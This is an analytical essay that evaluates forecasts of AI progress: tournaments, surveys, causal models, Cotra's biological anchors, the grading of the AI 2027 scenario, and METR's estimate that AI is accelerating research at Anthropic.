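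The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust. But they found no correlation between accuracy and those views, and the most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ consistently on the chance of disaster by 2100. Judging distant risks may take a different skill, or 38 questions may be too few to identify the better forecasters. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

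### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI analysed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people predicted how things would stand at the end of 2025. Most had found it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three quarters claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table also shows how far off a forecaster would have been by assuming no change:

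| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Error of median | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points | 9 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points | 48 points |
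| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point | 17 points |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14bn | $26bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. Many respondents had expected SWE-bench Verified scores to climb quickly to about 90%, as scores on other benchmarks had after they began to rise steeply. Respondents' forecasts for Cybench were too low. Some ignored the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

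Respondents did worse on questions about the wider world. They overestimated public concern so much that a forecast of no change would have been about eight times closer to the actual result. They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

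Part of the revenue error came from the survey. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. From the correct starting point, that would have given about $22 billion and removed roughly 40% of the error. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, but judging by what they wrote, many respondents had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year.

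People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was little help in choosing between long-range views. Some people who expect human-level machines much later also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but they don't think the scores show how close AI is to doing everything people can.

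### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2022 tournament collected all its forecasts within a few months. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Murphy and colleagues describe in their white paper, surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. Repeated surveys should show how their beliefs change, and whether the people who were right about the near future disagree with the others about the more distant future.

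Early results resemble those of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the survey wave of November and December 2025, in which panellists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

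One reader objected that the jump was smaller than it looked. The test set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly 7 percentage points. When the panel made its forecasts, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Luck matters a good deal with so few problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and anyone forecasting the best score has to allow for the chance that one of many models gets lucky. But luck explains only part of the error, since Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

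Experts and superforecasters on the panel usually made similar forecasts. When they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves, and a quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Many of the panel's other forecasts can't be checked for years. For example, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with 36 in 2024.

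FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between the panel and the respondents to AI Digest's survey. The survey's median forecast was 40% by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Todd, who joined the panel that August, predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most of its members. The panel's typical forecast was therefore lower than the survey's, even though it was made later and covered an extra year. The two groups may have had different versions of the score in mind. If they didn't, the survey respondents' closer attention to AI seems to have helped them more than several extra months of information helped the panel.

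### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd scored his own forecasts and other people's against 18 months of progress:

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
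| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd had expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it got close to that score more than three years early. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too low. Revenue is the only area where he may have been too optimistic, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

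Todd chose which forecasts to include, and a different selection might have shown smaller errors. He also scored the forecasts in October, though all but one of those in the table were for the end of 2026. A forecast of three hours by December can prove too low in April, but we can't know it was too high until December. Scoring early therefore tends to pick out the forecasts that were too low. This can't explain the size of the error on FrontierMath, where the score was already almost three times the forecast.

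Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Someone who thought AI was mostly hype would have predicted the same, so the prediction is weak evidence that a forecaster understood AI. It was harder to make for someone who also expected rapid progress, because they had to predict benchmark scores and economic effects separately. Epoch quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect, but become useful only as fast as sceptics expect. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern well, since it grew faster than even the optimists among AI Digest's readers had predicted.

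### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd attributes much of his error to relying on older trends. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon was too low for much the same reason.

The participants in the 2022 tournament seem to have had a stronger version of this habit. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of spending on large training runs with Epoch's. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and experts (not all of them in AI) by 6% to 20%. Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Over five years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.7, while growth of 34% multiplies it by more than 4. Anyone who expects spending to grow this slowly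 will also expect slow progress on benchmarks.

Todd's other explanation is that he treated percentage scores as if they rose in a straight line. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% may next double to 8% rather than rise to 6%. Forecasters can allow for this by extrapolating the odds (the score divided by one minus the score), because the odds can keep multiplying while the score levels off near 100%.

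FrontierMath shows how much this matters. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 40%. A year earlier it had been 2%, or 24% once OpenAI announced its o3 model. Extending either year's progress by nine months gives these forecasts for September 2026:

| Score at the end of 2024 | Straight line | Constant growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 69% | 90% |
| 24% (with o3) | 52% | 54% |

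The actual score was 94%. Working with the odds would have removed most of the error for a forecaster who started from 2%. It would have made almost no difference for one who started from 24%, and progress in 2026 was far faster than in 2025 on either scale. Todd's explanation therefore accounts for part of the error, and how much depends on which starting point a forecaster considered typical.

Superforecasters may also have learned habits from politics that don't suit AI. Governments mostly stay in power and treaties mostly hold, so assuming that little will change is a good start on political questions, and it worked well across the 38 questions of the 2022 tournament. Conversely, Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI succeeded by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic charts, even when the results sounded like science fiction.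 Nardo thinks this works much less well for politics, economics and culture.

This would explain why superforecasters did worse than experts on AI, but not why the experts' forecasts were also too low, or why AI Digest's respondents, who had little attachment to the status quo, underestimated revenue by half. It also doesn't fit climate technology, where superforecasters expected too much change.

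The four misses are also weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because all four results came from better language models. Suppose that each probability in the 2022 table is the chance of a result at least as good as the one that occurred. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 for the superforecasters, or about 1 in 32,000, and about 1 in 500 for the experts. At the other extreme, if a single advance determined all four results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The actual chance is somewhere between these extremes, so the experts may have missed all four results because of one moderately unlucky judgement about language models.

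### Is AI a special case?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail, but he reports that some experts see no problem. There is a reasonable case for their view, since good forecasters will sometimes be wrong, and when many outcomes depend on the same cause, forecasters' errors will occur together. Surprising advances also get more attention than forecasts that came true.

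If forecasters were well calibrated, about half of results would exceed their median forecasts. In AI Digest's survey, four of the five benchmark results did, two of them barely. Four or more would do so by chance about 19% of the time even if the five were independent. Other evidence is also mixed. An analysis of Metaculus's earlier AI questions found weak signs that users had expected slightly more progress than occurred.

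A wider choice of questions would probably make AI look less unusual. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) lists some questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, including how many papers on language processing researchers would post online by 2030 and what share of US GDP software would make up in late 2030. Such quantities are less prone to sudden jumps than test scores. Their drawback, according to the essay, is that the answers have little bearing on any particular decision.

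The case against an anomaly is good for one-year forecasts by people who follow AI closely. It is much weaker for the 2022 tournament and the expert panel, where errors were large and mostly in one direction, and Todd found errors in the same direction again in 2026. Correlation between questions can explain one bad year more easily than several. But there are still few separate tests, because results arrive slowly. After three years, the 2022 tournament had answers to 38 of its 172 questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, had clear answers to 69 of the 111 questions in a set of forecasts that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019.

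### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, and at much lower cost. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were about as accurate as superforecasters on general subjects. Half of ForecastBench uses published data, such as share prices and conflict records, and half uses questions from prediction markets and similar sites. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models.

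Parity here means the institute could not detect a difference. The comparison is also indirect, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The choice of systems mattered, since a team of all 274 lost by 12 points. The best professionals also kept a small lead over individual AI systems, with four of the ten beating every one.

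de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes similar results from another Metaculus contest, in which AI systems held five of the top ten places in August. He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since started working with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success, but the public rankings agree with him.

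There is no sign yet that AI systems forecast AI progress better than people do. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year, as they did with the Millennium Prize problems. AI systems draw on the same published trends as people, and may learn the same caution from records of past events. Their good results come mainly from questions settled within weeks or months. Forecasts of AI progress often cover a year or more, and a system released this summer has had no time to build a record on those.

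Governments and grant-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how fast AI would progress if a country restricted chip exports. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander's contacts there expect the systems to improve gradually, but still consider them worse than the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

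Scoring such forecasts is difficult because only one of the two futures happens. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens instead.

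## Scenarios and causal models of AI development

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend assume that the causes of past progress will stay equally strong. That assumption may fail for AI, because AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. Some forecasters therefore build causal models, which calculate progress from inputs such as computing power and researchers' work, and let progress change those inputs. Others write scenarios, which are detailed stories about how events might unfold.

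### Feedback as an equation

The simplest model of the loop between AI and AI research is a single growth equation:

growth rate of S = k × S^(a − b)

- S is the quality of AI software. It doubles when developers can get the same results from half the computing power.
- k is the growth rate at the start, when S is 1.
- a is how strongly better AI increases the amount of research done.
- b is how strongly each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

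Growth speeds up if a is greater than b and slows down if b is greater than a. Suppose the first doubling of S takes 12 months, and each doubling of S doubles the research done per month (a = 1). In one run, returns diminish quickly, and each doubling needs 2.5 times as much research as the one before (b is about 1.3). In the other, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as much (b is about 0.6).

| Doubling | Returns diminish quickly | Returns diminish slowly |
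|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 15 months | 9 months |
| Third | 19 months | 7 months |
| Fourth | 23 months | 5 months |
| Fifth | 29 months | 4 months |
| All five | 98 months | 37 months |

AI's help matters a great deal even when progress slows down. If the amount of research stayed constant, the fifth doubling in the first run would take 39 years. In the second run, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. That can't happen, so something outside the equation, such as the supply of chips, would have to limit progress first.

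The first doubling takes 12 months in both runs, so forecasters can't use data from before AI did much research to tell which run better matches the real world.

Realistic models also include computing power, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas but the same number of chips will not progress ten times as fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes another feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power, and the computing power makes AI better.

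### Starting from the human brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long report on when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People call it the biological anchors report, because it uses the brain and evolution to estimate how much computation such a system would need. It works roughly like this:

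1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 operations per second.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Her lowest starting point, about 10^24 operations, was what one brain performs between birth and adulthood. Her highest, about 10^41, was what all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed an artificial network of roughly the brain's capacity and worked out how much training it would need.
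3. Lower the requirement over time as algorithms improve. She assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
4. Estimate what developers will be able to afford, given cheaper chips and bigger budgets. She expected a training run costing $1 billion by 2025.
5. Find the year when the affordable amount passes the required amount. Since all the inputs are uncertain, this gives a probability for each year, and the median was around 2050.

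Cotra assumed a rate of algorithmic progress that proved much too slow. Epoch AI later estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, that reduces the requirement by a factor of about 33,000, compared with 16 for Cotra's halving every two and a half years. Her spending figure was much closer, since the largest training runs of the mid-2020s cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody can check her estimate of the computation needed for a transformative system until one exists.

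In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that developers might not need slow, compute-intensive training on long tasks, which made the lower estimates of the compute required more plausible. She also gave more weight to the possibility that early successes would raise spending and speed up research, which the original calculation had largely left out. The report stated each input separately, so readers could replace a wrong input and recalculate the date, which they can't do with a survey answer that gives only a year.

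Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues for this kind of reasoning from first principles, and against extrapolating from what AI can already do. He grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can do at least somewhat well. For tasks that AI can't do at all, he thinks it fails badly, and he gives several examples:

- In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level AI they had covered in 20 years. Extending their answers put human-level AI a century or more away.
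- In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. Neural networks then learned many tasks that nobody had spelled out.
- In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It did not mention programming, mathematics or generating images.

Erdil's most recent example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate assumes that language models could affect 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that 23% of those would be worth automating, or 4.6% of all tasks. If costs on those tasks fall by 15%, productivity on them rises by about 18%, and the whole economy gains about 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of the language models of the time. He objects to the 20% because he expects AI to learn many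 tasks outside it within ten years. If AI could do 60% of tasks and all of them were worth automating, the same calculation would give about 11%.

Erdil's own forecast starts from the fact that brains exist. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations by the age of 30, and by 2025 developers could already afford that much for training, so they lack only an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and Erdil argues from the laws of thermodynamics that its search can't have used more than 10^45 operations. Suppose that people have used 10^30 operations in their search so far, and that the total needed is equally likely to fall within any of the 15 powers of ten between those two figures. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then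 argues that the true chance should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption that all powers of ten are equally likely, for which nobody has good evidence. First-principles models also rely on extrapolation, since the error in Cotra's report came from an assumed trend in algorithms. Erdil's reasoning better predicted the order in which AI would learn things. He expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than perception and movement, because evolution has given people very efficient algorithms for seeing and moving but not for science. This fits the milestones in AI Impacts' surveys, where mathematics came decades earlier than researchers had predicted and folding laundry came later.

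### Grading *What 2026 Looks Like*

Models like these give a date but little detail about the years before it. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, tried to fill in that detail with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year description of 2022 to 2026 that he wrote at a weekend workshop. The table uses the hits and misses that Nardo listed. It adds the export controls, from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), and a prediction about the board game Diplomacy.

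| Prediction from 2021 | Result |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, then become agents | Correct |
| By 2023, AI earns enough to pay for training runs of over $100 million | Correct |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10^25 operations | About right |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Correct |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Correct |
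| Governments impose sweeping export controls on AI chips | Correct (the US did so in 2022) |
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025 | Too late (Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022) |
| AI propaganda surges | Much less than he feared |
| The internet splits into separate ideological versions, such as a Christian one | Wrong |
| AI censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Not as predicted |
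| AI persuasion changes people's political views | "Probably just wrong", according to Kokotajlo |

This is a good record for a story written over a year before ChatGPT, though some of the correct predictions are more impressive than others. The training-run figure was precise and could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten. "The age of the AI assistant" is so vague that a generous grader could have marked it correct under many different outcomes in 2026.

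Nardo argues that the technical forecasts were accurate and most of the political and cultural ones were not. No trend line shows what a president will think about AI or whether the US and China will negotiate. Nardo expects those questions to matter increasingly, so a good record of forecasting capabilities will become less useful for predicting how AI turns out.

The export controls are an exception, a political decision that Kokotajlo predicted correctly. They may have been easier to predict because they followed from a technical forecast that AI would depend on scarce chips, which governments would then want to control. The failed predictions were about how millions of people would respond to AI, which neither computing power nor test scores determine. Still, a dozen claims by one author can't establish a general rule.

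### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. It was rewritten from scratch after a complete draft was discarded. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates programming early in 2027 and builds superintelligence within the year. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

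AI 2027 is named after the year its authors considered most likely, but their median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's, for an AI that could replace the best human programmers, was 2030. Both therefore thought it more likely than not that events would happen later than in the scenario.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compare the scenario with events, and Nardo and You and Bye add later evidence:

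| Claim in *AI 2027* | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents appear in mid-2025, but unreliability limits their use | They did | Correct |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October | Four months early |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year at the end of 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion | Slightly too low |
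| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months | Lead too large |
| Leading company earns $55 billion a year in 2026 | Anthropic reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July | Too low |
| China combines its AI projects by mid-2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete | Wrong |
| Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months | Roughly right |

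According to You and Bye, Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud providers as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. OpenAI's revenue rate was just over $40 billion in August, so the scenario's revenue figure was too low only because of Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's pace for each quantitative prediction. For example, the scenario predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise 13 points from 72% by mid-2025. It rose 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted pace. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's. By August the group put it at 70% to 90%, and wrote that at 75%, full automation of programming would come in mid-2027.

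The overall pace depends on how the predictions are weighted and graded. Seven of the 15 individual predictions for 2025 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so giving each prediction equal weight would have raised February's figure from 65% to a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category because it was less interested in computing power than in what that power makes possible. Time horizons could be graded as either on schedule or at two thirds of the predicted pace, because the chart published with the scenario contained an error and a grader could use either that chart or a central run of the model behind it. The group also graded its own work, although it published every quantitative prediction and result in a spreadsheet for others to check.

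### The AI Futures model

After *AI 2027*, the same group built the AI Futures model, which simulates the feedback loop month by month. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

The model originally used METR's time horizons to predict when full automation would happen, but nobody knows how long a horizon that requires. In August 2026 the group added two methods, one that extrapolates revenue and one that extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

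The group also published a simpler version of the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already doubled programmers' speed, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the excess doubles every three and a half months instead, the date moves to November 2027.

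The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 4 in April 2026, while a METR study of programmers found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The group's members also disagreed about when the Automated Coder would arrive. In August, their medians were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

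Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier twice that year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that it went from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April because METR's new trend was faster and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He was impressed enough to cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

### METR's estimate of acceleration

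In November 2026, outsiders got their first detailed look at whether AI was speeding up research inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

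*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. It also reports a guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a part when it began in late 2025. It expresses confidence that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and identifies no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing for another year.

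The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

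Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubling to find how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If software had supplied half of earlier progress, it would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If it had supplied two thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra allows for other uncertainties by using a range of 2 to 3.
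2. Finding better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, fourfold work merely doubles the rate of discovery. Researchers' work must therefore have sped up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the speed-up needed may be about 10 times.

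Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra says matches surprisingly well. Such reports are weak evidence. In a METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools from early 2025 had saved them time, when the tools had actually slowed them down. Cotra's second step also depends on researchers' work and computing power mattering equally. If researchers' work mattered twice as much, the estimate of 4 to 9 times would shrink to about 3 to 5.

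Almost nobody had expected AI R&D to accelerate this much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected it, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was surprised that they had not seen it coming, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

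The AI Futures model also did badly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply AI alone has made AI research 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which predicted the fastest progress, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. By this measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which had still looked too fast in August. The error is also evidence against the idea that technical forecasts are the reliable ones, because the speed of AI research is a highly technical quantity.

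All the group's members now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. This is an AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group reached the new date partly by extending recent trends, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 and one to mid-2028. It also kept only the existing model's simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027.

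That last figure deserves the least trust, because the selected futures come from the extreme end of a model that had just failed its most important test, and the group had not yet worked out why. Most of the other methods rely on Anthropic's data or its staff's impressions, so they are not independent checks. If the true speed-up at Anthropic is 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.24, and the model was not badly wrong.

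### Redactions and Google's steady trend

Readers can't judge METR's estimate for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on redacted material. It added that much of this material could be read in more than one way, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The redacted evidence might make a stronger case than the published benchmarks do, but outsiders can't verify that.

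Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, as Cotra reports, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said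 it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

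Both companies could be right about themselves, since they have different models and may use them differently. Each also has reasons to prefer its own account. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors think its progress is speeding up, and a company that says AI isn't yet building itself gives regulators less reason to step in. METR is independent and took no payment, which makes its estimate the best available. But the estimate covers one company over one year, so we can't infer from it that the whole field has sped up, or whether returns to research diminish quickly or slowly.

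### What a scenario is for

Graders can score parts of a scenario but can rarely score the whole. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The scenario will therefore probably be wrong somewhere, even if its author is an excellent forecaster. *AI 2027* makes far more than ten claims. It also has two endings, and at most one of them can happen. If governments slow AI down because they fear the "race" ending, nobody will find out whether that ending was realistic.

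Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go. They still think it is worth trying, because writing out a whole sequence of events forces an author to notice questions that someone predicting only a date can skip. A forecaster can give a 30% chance of automated AI research by 2028 without deciding who would control it or whether another country would steal it, but an author who describes that year month by month has to decide both.

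The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments use forecasts to prepare for plausible scenarios without first agreeing on how likely each one is. Military planners do this for a war over Taiwan, because the war is plausible and being unprepared for it would be very damaging. Similarly, an agency could test its AI plans against one scenario in which AI research speeds up sharply and another in which it stalls. If better protection against the theft of AI models is worthwhile in both, the agency can start on it before anyone knows which is more likely.

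A vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is, and it can distract planners from others that nobody has written as well. Several scenarios with different outcomes would give them a better sense of what could happen.

RAND recommends choosing observable triggers in advance for decisions that depend on which scenario is unfolding. It suggests rethinking any plan that assumes slow progress if AI becomes able to complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. METR's time horizons give outsiders some idea of how close the first trigger is. The second depends on data that only the companies hold, so a government that adopted it would also need the power to see them.
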